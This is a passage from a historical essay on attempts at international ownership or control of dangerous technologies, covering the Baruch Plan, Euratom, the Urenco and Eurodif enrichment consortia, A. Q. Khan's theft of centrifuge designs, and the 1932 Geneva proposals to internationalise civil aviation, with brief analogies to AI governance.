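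An obvious remedy is to divide the exchange into smaller steps. Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief, had suggested in November 1945 starting with basic science, moving on to inspections and practical knowledge, and giving up the bombs last. A State Department version a month later would have let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete. But small steps only help if both sides agree on what each step is worth, and these two governments disagreed even about how strong they were. Some steps also cannot be reversed. A country that still has its plants can replace a bomb it has destroyed, but it cannot take back a map of uranium deposits or a lesson in reactor design. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to hold the talks might save a capable rival as much as one year of a five-year effort.

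Barnard and colleagues treated the order of steps as a separate matter for diplomats. They thought it would decide whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work once running. That is logically correct, but it left the hardest political question for later. The strategic balance of plants would have protected each country once the authority was complete, but during the years of construction most of the plants would still have been in the United States.

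Inspection posed a second problem, whatever order the steps came in. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown American bomber crews where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. The technology of the time made this worse. Summerscales notes that satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling later let governments monitor nuclear activity from outside a country's borders, which eased the deadlock over inspectors.

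### How much did Baruch's terms matter?

Many people have blamed Baruch. Oppenheimer later called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Summerscales writes that Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version immediately.

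Baruch's veto clause looks like a mistake. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it gained the United States very little. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could act against it, and even go to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Losing a vote wouldn't make a great power that was prepared to fight submit to a penalty. The clause also gave Gromyko a respectable objection, and in December he was still arguing that the plan violated the Charter.

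But dropping the clause would not have changed the order of steps or settled who would control the authority. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international body to be "in reality, probably… American". Summerscales exaggerates the difference between the two plans by describing the first as based on trust and the second as based on enforcement. The consultants had recommended international ownership because they didn't trust national promises. Baruch's terms explain the speed and form of the Soviet refusal better than they explain why the Soviets refused at all.

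### Stalin's resolve, and Truman's

Zaidi and Dafoe report that most historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept international control in any form. After August 1945 he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and he seems to have had little fear of an arms race. He thought he could catch up with the American programme or compensate in other ways, such as with larger conventional forces. Soviet documents described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable.

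About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This is a late recollection, but it fits the documents. It also makes Stalin's resolve harder to treat as a separate explanation for the plan's failure, because he was acting partly on the expectation that the Americans would keep their weapons.

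He was probably right about them. Truman was interested in international control early in 1946 but had lost interest by the middle of the year, as the United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe. From then on, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments negotiated mainly for propaganda. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one, since they expected to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. The overconfident forecasts of the American lead therefore harmed the negotiations by making failure seem a minor loss.

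### Secrecy and domestic politics

Secrecy helped protect those forecasts from criticism. Bush and others who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner couldn't argue the point openly with Groves, who controlled the information. Very few people knew how small the American arsenal was, even while the two governments were arguing over its surrender. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan calling for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947.

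In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies turned the American public, and some scientists, against sharing anything. Opinion was already confused. In polls from September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 percent thought the country couldn't keep it for long.

The evidence doesn't show whether more openness would have saved the plan. Officials who knew how fast the Soviet programme was moving might have wanted a treaty more, or they might have wanted to destroy the programme. Several American generals and writers were calling for a preventive attack in these years, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for one.

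Truman picked Baruch as negotiator largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, but soon regretted the choice. Baruch had little technical knowledge and refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants' plan, which gave him a personal reason to change it. He told a Senate committee about the veto proposal before he told the United Nations, as Papers Past's *Big Five's Right of Veto* records. Most of the American press approved of the proposal. With this support at home, he had little room to give it up in negotiations.

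The scientists who might have pressed for better terms spent most of their political effort in the first half of 1946 on the domestic fight over civilian control of atomic energy, which ended with the Atomic Energy Act. This probably weakened their scrutiny of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But a better-informed American delegation would still have faced the same Soviet government and the same problem of which side would make concessions first.

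### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 to find lessons for governing powerful technologies, including AI. They are most surprised that a proposal that would normally look naive became official American policy. They attribute this to a frightening new weapon and a recent war that had discredited ordinary politics. The supporters included both idealists and hard-headed officials who thought mainly about American power. The officials' backing was crucial in getting a proposal made, but they abandoned it as soon as the talks went badly.

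Their other lessons are less encouraging. Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information and leads to poor decisions. Technical experts can shape a proposal, but they lose influence when they don't understand politics. Policy tends to come from improvisation and personal rivalry more than from grand strategy. Trying to cooperate is also risky, because a government can give away information or bargaining power and get nothing back.

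Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the period is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result, so they rely more on how people reasoned and behaved than on the outcome. A single case can still show what is possible. The American government did propose to hand over its monopoly, even if half-heartedly, so such a proposal can happen. One case is much weaker evidence of what usually happens, such as whether secrecy generally does more harm than good.

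Historians have also written far more about American decisions than about Soviet ones, and Zaidi and Dafoe rely mostly on other historians' work, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. Their explanation of Truman's and Baruch's actions is therefore better supported than their explanation of Stalin's.

### Could any version have passed?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement. The changes they think might have done so are all large changes in circumstances rather than in the plan's text. They include less conflict between the two powers over Europe and Asia, rough equality in both conventional and nuclear forces, and leaders far more worried about an arms race. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that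 if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.

There was only one negotiation, so nobody can prove that each obstacle was enough by itself to make the plan fail. That is still plausible, because the main obstacles did not depend on Baruch. The consultants' own version required early access to Soviet territory, left American bombs in place for years, and would have created a body that Soviet officials expected the Americans to run.

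Zaidi and Dafoe think that even a signed treaty could have broken down quickly, because monitoring was difficult and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were getting worse. The plan's technical basis was also weaker than it seemed, since denaturing did not work as hoped and, as Summerscales notes, uranium proved too plentiful for anyone to control every mine. When governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they left nuclear plants under national control.

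## Did shared ownership of nuclear fuel plants stop the spread of enrichment?

Several European governments pooled parts of the nuclear fuel business after 1946, although no government handed its nuclear plants to a world authority. The first arrangement was Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to set up in 1957. On paper it resembled a regional version of the Atomic Development Authority, because it would own fissile material and control its supply.

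### Euratom as owner and buyer

France wanted this monopoly most. French negotiators told their partners that a single owner would give everyone equal access to nuclear material and properly check how it was used. Without such checks, they said, the Americans would refuse to cooperate or would impose their own controls. Deschamps, in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, thinks France mainly wanted to stop West Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to get cheap material for French plants. In December 1956 the French delegation even asked for ten years of preferential supply.

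West Germany, which wanted to build up its own industry, resisted the monopoly. France then accepted three exceptions, allowing a member to buy from abroad if Euratom's material was too scarce, cost too much or came on terms different from those of the world market. In February 1957 the six governments also agreed that Euratom would own only "special" fissile materials, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, while ore and natural uranium stayed with their owners.

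This ownership changed very little. The treaty gives anyone who lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and safety rules. A power company can therefore burn Euratom's uranium much as if the company owned it, whereas the American government charged companies for using the fuel it owned. Euratom also does not own material that a member sets aside for defence, so its ownership did not hinder France's development of the bomb.

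The community had more real power over contracts. Article 52 of the treaty set up the Euratom Supply Agency, with first refusal on nuclear material produced in member states and an "exclusive right to conclude contracts" for supply from inside or outside the community. The Agency began work in June 1960. In practice, the buyer and seller agree on terms, and their contract isn't valid in community law until they send it to the Agency.

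The Agency has sometimes used this right to restrain a buyer. In 1993 KLE, a German nuclear power company, submitted a contract for 400 tonnes of uranium, which the Agency would sign only with conditions. KLE complained to the European Commission. *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) records the company's argument that the Agency had missed its deadline of ten working days. KLE also thought the conditions were excessive because the Agency could have built up emergency stocks instead. The Commission answered that the Agency was examining contracts one by one and had not imposed a rigid quota on all buyers, according to the copy of the decision on LawPlayer, a legal database. The dispute was about supply policy, not nuclear weapons. Euratom never took over its members' enrichment plants or stopped them from building new ones.

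### The American near-monopoly

In the 1960s, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had a monopoly on supplying enrichment to European and other Western companies that needed reactor fuel in quantity. The United States and the Soviet Union controlled most enrichment until 1970, according to *URENCO 1970‒2020*, a history from the Laka Foundation, a Dutch anti-nuclear archive. Britain, France and China also had enrichment plants, but had built them for their weapons programmes.

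The United States had a practical monopoly on uranium enrichment in the West. No treaty forbade other Western countries to enrich uranium, but gaseous diffusion was secret and the plants were enormous. Centrifuges threatened this monopoly because they use far less electricity and work economically in smaller plants. American officials had also seen that centrifuges were a security danger. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes research by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, which found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant for weapons in secret, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

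In the 1970s customers had new reasons to seek alternatives to American enrichment. The oil crisis led governments to plan many more reactors, and in 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked. India exploded a nuclear device the same year, which made suppliers warier about what they sold and to whom. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by independent experts, lists doubts about foreign suppliers among the reasons countries want their own fuel plants, along with prestige, industrial benefits and export sales.

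A dominant supplier can discourage others from building plants only while customers trust it to deliver. The 1974 closure gave the Europeans customers, but it can't explain why they started to build, because they had begun several years earlier.

### Urenco and Eurodif

Europe's two enrichment consortia shared very different things with their members:

| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Iran |
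| Plants | One in each partner country, and later one in the United States | One, in France |
| Method | Centrifuges, with the technology open to all three partners | Gaseous diffusion, with the key technology held by France alone |
| What a partner received | Part of the business, access to the technology and a veto | Enriched uranium in proportion to its investment |

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges when they agreed to work together. WISE International, a campaign group, dates their declaration of principles to November 1968 and their agreement on a joint company to March 1969. The IAEA's expert group says their main motive was commercial, because none of them could have enriched uranium at a competitive price for its own reactors alone. They also hoped that joint control would keep the technology from spreading. A plant in West Germany was still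 politically sensitive, so the first German-owned capacity was in a joint plant in the Netherlands with an international staff.

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, which the UK government published as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), bars each of them from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government with a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and may pursue it alone only if they haven't accepted the offer within four months.

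A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies. It decides on safeguards, the sites of major plants, exports of equipment and any transfer of the technology to outsiders. Its decisions must be unanimous, so each government has a veto. The companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and the governments promised that nothing from the project would help a state without nuclear weapons to get them. A partner could leave after ten years by giving a year's notice, but the safeguards and secrecy rules would stay in force until the governments had agreed on how to continue them.

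This monopoly applied only among the partners and only to commercial use. At first it was also looser than the treaty suggests. According to the IAEA's experts, the partners had planned to develop one centrifuge together, but each had already spent too much on its own design to give it up, so in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They also abandoned equal investment in every plant, and at one stage the host country owned 90 percent of its plant. Through the late 1970s and 1980s, Urenco was in practice three national companies, each able to design, build and run centrifuges without the others.

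Urenco's 1993 reorganisation made the partner countries much more dependent on each other. It concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research in Germany. A government that left now could keep its existing plant running, but would find it hard and expensive to make new centrifuges. This dependence probably binds the partners more tightly than the treaty's withdrawal clause, which requires only a year's notice.

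Eurodif was simpler, because France ran the plant and kept the technology while its partners put up money and took their share of the uranium. But some partners turned out not to need the uranium. Italy had committed to 23 percent of the output and had to pay for it even though it built fewer reactors than planned. Iran had the same problem and eventually got most of its initial investment back. France's share of the consortium grew as its partners' shares shrank.

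The IAEA's experts thought Eurodif was the better model for preventing the spread of weapons, because its foreign partners learned nothing about how to enrich uranium. They also saw why countries might not want to join such a scheme. When Eurodif had to replace diffusion with centrifuges, for instance, its foreign shareholders couldn't examine the technical risks and had to rely on France's confidential assessment of an investment that was partly theirs.

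Italy, Spain and Belgium joined Eurodif and still have no enrichment plants, though nobody knows whether they would have built any without it. Iran was also a partner, but it built its own plants using centrifuge designs that came from the Urenco consortium.

### How Khan took the designs

The centrifuge designs leaked through a Dutch subcontractor. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, worked from 1972 to 1975 at FDO, an Amsterdam firm that was developing centrifuges for the Dutch government. According to a declassified transcript published by the National Security Archive, he learned the Almelo plant's secret processes at FDO and then directed a project to build a similar plant in Pakistan.

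Urenco's other governments heard about this late. A minister told the British parliament that Urenco's Joint Committee discussed the allegations in June 1979 (Hansard 1979). Tam Dalyell, a member of parliament, repeatedly asked why the Dutch had told their partners nothing for four years. In January 1980 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far Dutch officials had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard 1980). She also rejected Dalyell's suggestion of moving the enrichment plants out of the Netherlands, calling it neither appropriate nor feasible.

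The Dutch government published its report the following month. The investigators said they could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. But Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on Dutch nuclear history, says parliament received a heavily censored version. In 2005 a radio programme obtained the secret version, which showed that the investigators had known by July 1979 that Khan had been able to copy some of the most advanced centrifuge technology of the time.

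Pakistan used the technology for its own weapons programme, and Khan then sold it. In February 2004 he confessed to supplying North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that inspectors had found an extensive Iranian enrichment programme based on Urenco's designs. Iran admitted receiving drawings and parts from middlemen, some of them Pakistani. Diplomats told the newspaper that equipment in Libya was clearly based on designs by Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate.

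Shared ownership wasn't the only cause of the leak. The Dutch government had its own centrifuge programme and subcontractors, so Khan could have stolen Dutch designs from a purely national project. His access to the German designs is harder to explain without the partnership. By sharing technology, the partners seem to have increased what one careless firm could lose. Their joint supervision also didn't help much if the government that first learned of the problem could keep it from the others for years.

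### The black box

In the 1990s Urenco's partners had to decide how to build a plant in the United States without spreading the technology further. The Washington Agreement of 1992, reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), set up a framework between the three governments and the United States for a joint venture there using the European process. Under the resulting arrangement, which people in the industry call a "black box", the American plant receives finished centrifuges and runs them, but its operators don't learn how to make them.

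The IAEA's experts say that some of Urenco's classified information still has to enter the United States for the plant to get a licence, and an agreement between the four governments controls what goes in and what comes back. Urenco and its shareholders are responsible for the plant's business case.

France later adopted a similar arrangement when it replaced the old Eurodif plant. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff allowed the French company Areva to use Urenco's centrifuge process for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium. Urenco and Areva each took half of a separate company, Enrichment Technology Company, which develops and makes the centrifuges. The two owners still compete to sell enriched uranium, as the European Commission wanted. More companies and countries could therefore run centrifuges, while the ability to make them stayed in one firm overseen by four governments.

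Urenco, a European consortium, began production at its American plant in Eunice, New Mexico, in 2010. Power Magazine puts the plant's capacity at about 4.3 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year, roughly a third of American demand. The United States once enriched uranium for most of the West but now depends on Urenco for much of its own supply.

But France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and decades of experience with enrichment, so neither needed Urenco's machines to make a bomb. The black box has protected Urenco's secrets in friendly countries, but this is weak evidence that it would protect them in a host country that lacks the technology and badly wants it.

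### Inspection instead of ownership

Governments chose inspection for most of the world. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, but commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on its nuclear activities. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which many governments take to include enrichment. Some recent writers want an "IAEA for AI" on the same model.

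Centrifuge plants are awkward to inspect because the owner wants to protect trade secrets and inspection agencies would rather their own staff didn't learn how to build the machines. The IAEA's expert group describes a compromise in which inspectors regularly measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant without going into the centrifuge hall. They can also visit the hall at short notice to check that nobody is enriching uranium further than the owner has declared. Tiny particles left on surfaces and equipment help show what the plant has been making.

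These checks work only at plants that inspectors know about. The experts warn that a large office conference room could hold enough centrifuges to make material for a bomb, and that most industrialised countries could build such a facility if they didn't care about the cost. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Even so, Iran's centrifuge programme stayed largely secret until 2002.

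Diplomats repeatedly considered shared plants as a remedy. An IAEA study in 1975–77 examined regional fuel centres, focusing mainly on plants that extract plutonium. It found them technically sound but raised concerns about technology transfer and obstruction by the host country. Talks on international storage of plutonium ended without agreement in 1982, and a committee on guarantees of supply also failed to reach one. The main obstacle was that governments could not agree on what a country should have to promise before taking part. Interest then faded as countries built fewer reactors than they had expected.

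Interest revived in 2004, when the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, appointed the expert group. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, describes the debate of those years as largely a response to fear that more countries would acquire fuel plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) covers several schemes that followed, including an American fuel reserve, an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Russia, and a German proposal for a multilateral plant.

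The expert group had also considered a fuel bank, through which the IAEA would guarantee supply to a country whose normal supplier had cut it off for non-commercial reasons. The experts expected that countries using the bank would have to give up their own enrichment. They also saw a weakness in the guarantee, because the agency's board would have to approve it and a worried buyer would therefore depend on 35 governments instead of one or a few.

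The IAEA opened a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received the uranium in 2019. The bank can hold 90 tonnes, about enough to load one large power reactor. Countries don't have to give up enrichment to use it, and governments that guard their right to enrich would hardly have accepted a bank with that condition. The bank therefore removes one reason to build an enrichment plant, but it doesn't stop a country that has other reasons.

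Reasons other than fuel supply seem to matter when countries decide whether to build enrichment plants. Macdonald's *More than We Need* projects that the world will have more enrichment capacity than it requires, so a shortage of fuel would not explain a decision to build more. Yet its introduction warns that Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey might still build plants that could support a weapons option.

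### The countries that enrich today

Nine states still have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. This count comes from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The yearbook also lists significant enrichment plants in 14 countries. Plants were operating in 11 of them, and Japan's was idle. The status of Argentina's was uncertain, as was that of Iran's after Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 and early 2026.

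Enrichment has spread slowly, and most countries with nuclear power buy enrichment services. In 2005, the IAEA's experts counted 13 countries enriching uranium. The only addition since then is North Korea, which had been one of Khan's customers and revealed its plant in 2010. Six of the 14 have no nuclear weapons: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands.

Urenco's success as a business has helped keep that option open. Its four plants have a little over a quarter of the capacity in SIPRI's list. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) describes large expansions by Urenco and Orano, the French company that now runs Areva's plant. Orano's expansion includes a new plant at Oak Ridge, the old Manhattan Project site. All the projects described are in countries that already enrich uranium.

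### What partners can do that inspectors can't

The IAEA's experts thought that shared plants made inspection easier because a few large plants need fewer inspectors than many small ones, and because staff from several countries are well placed to notice if the host starts to misuse a plant. Expelling the foreign staff would also serve as the public warning that American planners had counted on in 1946. No host government in Urenco or Eurodif has expelled foreign staff, so the deterrent is plausible but untested. Germany and the Netherlands also had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons, including American protection.

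The clearest thing shared ownership added was a veto. Each government in Urenco can forbid the sale of centrifuges or the licensing of their designs, while safeguards inspectors can report missing uranium but cannot block such deals. After 1993 the partners also depended on one another for parts of the technology, and no inspection agreement could have created that dependence.

These controls applied only to the partners and to transfers made through official channels. Khan bypassed the Joint Committee, and Pakistan belonged to neither consortium. Iran held a stake in Eurodif but still bought centrifuge drawings from Khan's network.

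## Why was aviation never placed under one international owner?

Urenco's partners shared a secret process and a handful of plants. Almost four decades earlier, diplomats had discussed international ownership of large aeroplanes, which were far more common and which factories in many countries could build. They met at the Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations.

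### Airliners and bombers

Many people in 1932 expected the next war to begin with air raids on cities. Even if every country took the obvious step of scrapping its bombers, mechanics could still fit airliners with bombs. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), French diplomats argued that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one.

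If countries abolished only their air forces, the advantage would pass to whichever had the most airliners. The French were thinking mainly of Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden Germany to have military aircraft, but it had a national airline, Deutsche Luft-Hansa. Davies (2004) writes in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* that French intelligence also knew Germany was training pilots in the Soviet Union.

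Limiting air forces without abolishing them raised the same problem. The French memorandum describes a race in which air forces had to keep growing to keep up with foreign civil aviation. A cap on airliners would have stopped the race, but it would also have held back a useful new industry. International ownership seemed to avoid this choice, because the number of airliners could grow without adding to any one country's military strength.

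The aircraft that worried people were a small part of civil aviation. In the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932), the United States reported 10,673 civil aeroplanes at the start of 1932. Its officials had sorted about 7,300 of them by type. Nearly two-thirds of these were open-cockpit landplanes that held at most three people, and only 885 were closed-cabin landplanes with five or more seats. A rule about large aircraft could therefore leave most private flying alone.

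The fear that airliners could be converted into bombers was reasonable at the time. A few years later, German forces used a bomber version of the Junkers Ju 52 airliner in the Spanish Civil War. By the Second World War, though, air forces had purpose-built bombers that were much faster and carried more than converted airliners.

### Tardieu's plan

The French war minister, André Tardieu, presented his plan on 5 February 1932, before the general debate had started. The plan, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932), used empty weight to separate harmless aircraft from dangerous ones. Governments would forbid their citizens to fly civil aircraft above a certain weight, or to build them except to fill international orders. Only an international air transport service could use these heavier aircraft, and the League would have a permanent right to requisition them.

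Tardieu divided military aircraft into three classes:

- **The heaviest** would go to the League, for an international air force that it would station and command.
- **Medium-weight aircraft** could stay in national air forces, but only if their owners promised to lend them to the League for action against an aggressor and let the League inspect them.
- **The lightest** would stay under national control in all circumstances.

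The League would thus have the strongest air force. Tardieu also recognised that no country would agree to be bombed without fighting back, so his plan would let a victim of illegal bombing use all its aircraft as soon as it had notified the League.

An international police force, made up of contingents from each country, would exist alongside the air force. It would have the right to cross borders and occupy places where war threatened. France offered a brigade, a light naval division, and a group of reconnaissance and fighter aircraft. Further contingents would help any country that was attacked.

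This was a much bigger change than taking airliners out of national hands, because a League that owned the only heavy bombers would need a reliable way to decide when to use them. The French acknowledged this and listed conditions without which the plan would be "ineffective and even unthinkable", including compulsory arbitration of disputes, an agreed definition of an aggressor and guarantees that the League would decide quickly. The League had been studying such questions for twelve years. None of the promises would take effect until every party had ratified the final treaty, so one reluctant government could hold up all the others.

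Six days later, the Spanish delegation made a simpler proposal to abolish military aviation completely and internationalise civil aviation. Nobody would have had to command an international bomber force, but the League would have had fewer means of stopping a country that cheated.

### How the international service would have worked

The French memorandum of April 1932 describes the proposed owner in the most detail. Bodies called International Air Transport Unions would own all large civil aircraft, or pass them to operating companies they controlled. There could be one Union or several, but each would have to cover a large part of the globe, and all of Europe would have to belong to the same one.

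An assembly of all the member states would decide which routes to open, change or close. A smaller council would prepare the assembly's decisions and award the routes to international companies, which would fly them under the Union's supervision. The companies would choose their pilots and directors from the member nationalities in fair proportions, but ground staff could come from the country where they worked.

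Each government would buy large aircraft from their owners and hand them over, and the value of the aircraft would count towards that government's joining fee. Members would then pay annual subsidies. The French expected the overall cost to governments to fall, because the Unions would end wasteful competition and duplicate routes. They also allowed for lines between a country and its colonies. If such a line was unlikely to pay for itself, the country that had asked for it would cover the loss.

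The French plan would have left aircraft manufacturing to individual countries. The Unions would study designs and buy licences, but they would divide orders among the member states by industrial capacity. This made the plan easier to accept, since no country would have to close its factories, but it also let every country with an aircraft industry keep the ability to make bombers. The later American plan for atomic energy could start from a scarce material, uranium, but aircraft manufacturing had no comparable chokepoint. At best, the French plan would have removed a ready-made reserve of bombers and forced a government that wanted more to spend time building them.

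A government could also have seized the Unions' aircraft. Airfields would have remained national property, and on any given night many of the aircraft would have been parked in a large member state. The League of Nations memorandum relies on the members' promise not to requisition or capture the aircraft. Foreign pilots might have raised the alarm, but they couldn't have flown every aircraft out in time.

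The size limit was another difficulty. In the memorandum, the French wrote it as x and left the number to later talks. They conceded in a footnote that they might have to limit engine power as well as weight. Any fixed number would also have become outdated as engineers learned to get more speed and range from an aircraft of the same weight. The compute limit that Hausenloy and colleagues propose for AI has the same weakness.

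### Britain offers supervision

British ministers agreed with the French about the danger. In February 1933 Anthony Eden, a junior foreign minister, told the conference that unregulated air power would "bring stark tragedy in its train", according to *Control of Aviation* in Papers Past. He argued that governments couldn't abolish air forces without some international control of civil aviation.

But the British never proposed common ownership. Stanley Baldwin, another senior minister, told parliament the following month that in November 1932 Britain had asked only for a thorough examination of whether effective control was feasible. He added that control must not hamper the development of aviation (Hansard, 1933). Members of parliament pressed the government on behalf of private flying and of air services within the British Empire. Hansard also records that ministers had considered written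 objections or comments on internationalisation from affected businesses.

On 16 March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a complete treaty, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). When a member of parliament asked him to promise to consult the House before accepting any control of civil aviation, MacDonald referred him to an annex on air armaments in the draft (Hansard). The British wanted a Permanent Disarmament Commission to study how to supervise civil aviation. Two years later Eden summed up all the British proposals as "supervision or international control of civil aviation, not internationalisation" (Hansard, 1935).

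Supervision would have cost airlines much less than a transfer of ownership, but it would have left the airliners in national hands. The British approach was also circular. Governments would not abolish their air forces until they had a way to control civil aircraft, but the body meant to find one would be created only under the disarmament treaty.

The British had also annoyed other delegations by proposing to ban aerial bombing except for "police" purposes, by which they meant bombing rebels and raiders in remote parts of the empire. The historian Dick Richardson, whom Davies quotes, says this made them "the laughing stock of Geneva", since most countries wanted to abolish bombers altogether. A country that kept bombers for use in its empire could also use them in a European war.

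### Objections from outside Europe

The governments that refused most clearly had less to fear from a neighbour's airliners. Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, said in February 1933 that the geographical position of the United States made international control of civil aviation neither feasible nor desirable there. No airliner of the time could carry a useful load of bombs across an ocean, so international control would have given the Americans little security.

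The Americans would also have had a lot to hand over. In 1931 American airlines carried 522,345 passengers on regular services. Thirty-two companies flew domestic routes, and seven flew routes abroad. All were private, and the American delegation told the League of Nations that the government gave them no subsidies, although it paid them to carry mail. The French offer of lower subsidies therefore appealed less to Washington than to European governments. The United States also did not belong to the League, which would have supervised the new owner.

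Canada took the lead on a joint reply. The U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers* shows that the Canadian delegation circulated a draft on 22 March 1933, meant to state the views of Japan, India, Canada and the United States. Washington approved it six days later. The final declaration, dated 3 April, added Argentina to the group and omitted India.

The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, described the declaration to parliament the following year. According to Hansard (1934), Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States had found internationalisation or international control outside Europe unacceptable because it presented "insuperable difficulties to fair, just and reasonable application". Simon knew of no other government that had opposed the idea outright, but there was no general agreement on it because nobody had worked out an effective practical scheme.

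A purely European scheme was still possible in principle, because the four governments had objected only to control outside Europe and the French memorandum had allowed for separate regional Unions. It would have been awkward, though, because British and French routes continued to colonies in Africa and Asia, and European governments would still have faced large American and Japanese civil fleets outside the system. Tardieu's own terms also required every party to ratify.

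Japan's delegates set a further condition in June 1933. They accepted an agreement against using civil aircraft for war, but Papers Past's *Disarmament Steps* reports that they would accept a ban on bombing only if other countries abolished aircraft carriers. Japan was an island country facing the American navy, so it was more concerned about carrier-based bombers than about European airliners.

### How the conference collapsed

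The conference never settled the aviation question because it failed over a larger dispute about German and French forces. Germany demanded the same rights as other countries, which meant ending the Treaty of Versailles's special limits on its forces. France would not reduce its own forces unless Britain and the United States made firmer promises to help if Germany attacked, and they refused.

German delegates walked out of the disarmament conference in July 1932. They returned after Britain, France and the United States agreed in December that Germany should have equal rights within a system that gave every nation security. Hitler was chancellor when the conference met again at the end of January 1933. MacDonald's draft treaty offered Germany equality in land forces within five years, but France then insisted on a four-year trial of the supervision system, and Britain accepted this in September.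 Germany left the conference for good on 14 October 1933 and then left the League.

The remaining governments tried private talks. According to the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume III* (1936), the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, wrote to delegates in January 1934 that its steering committee had thought their differences too great for a useful general discussion. In the spring he offered the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, a new plan to outlaw bombing. Time reported that the plan still allowed bombing for police purposes in places such as northwest India and Morocco, and that Barthou was unimpressed. In April Barthou declared that Germany's military budget made further negotiation impossible. The conference's main committee adjourned for the last time on 11 June 1934.

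Historians have argued ever since about who was to blame. Older British accounts blame French obstruction, while French historians point out that Germany had invaded France twice since 1870 and was already rearming in secret. Davies goes further and argues that France eventually made more concessions than any other great power. The question may matter less for aviation, because a friendlier Germany would not have changed the four governments' refusal or the British preference for supervision, and could not have supplied the numbers missing from the French scheme.

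### Whose interests did the plans serve?

Tardieu's plan wasn't entirely sincere. Louis Aubert, who helped devise it, privately called its central idea of common action against aggressors "unreal". Davies found in French archives that Aubert thought the plan "real as a tactic", a simple idea that could win over public opinion. It didn't win over the public in Britain or the United States.

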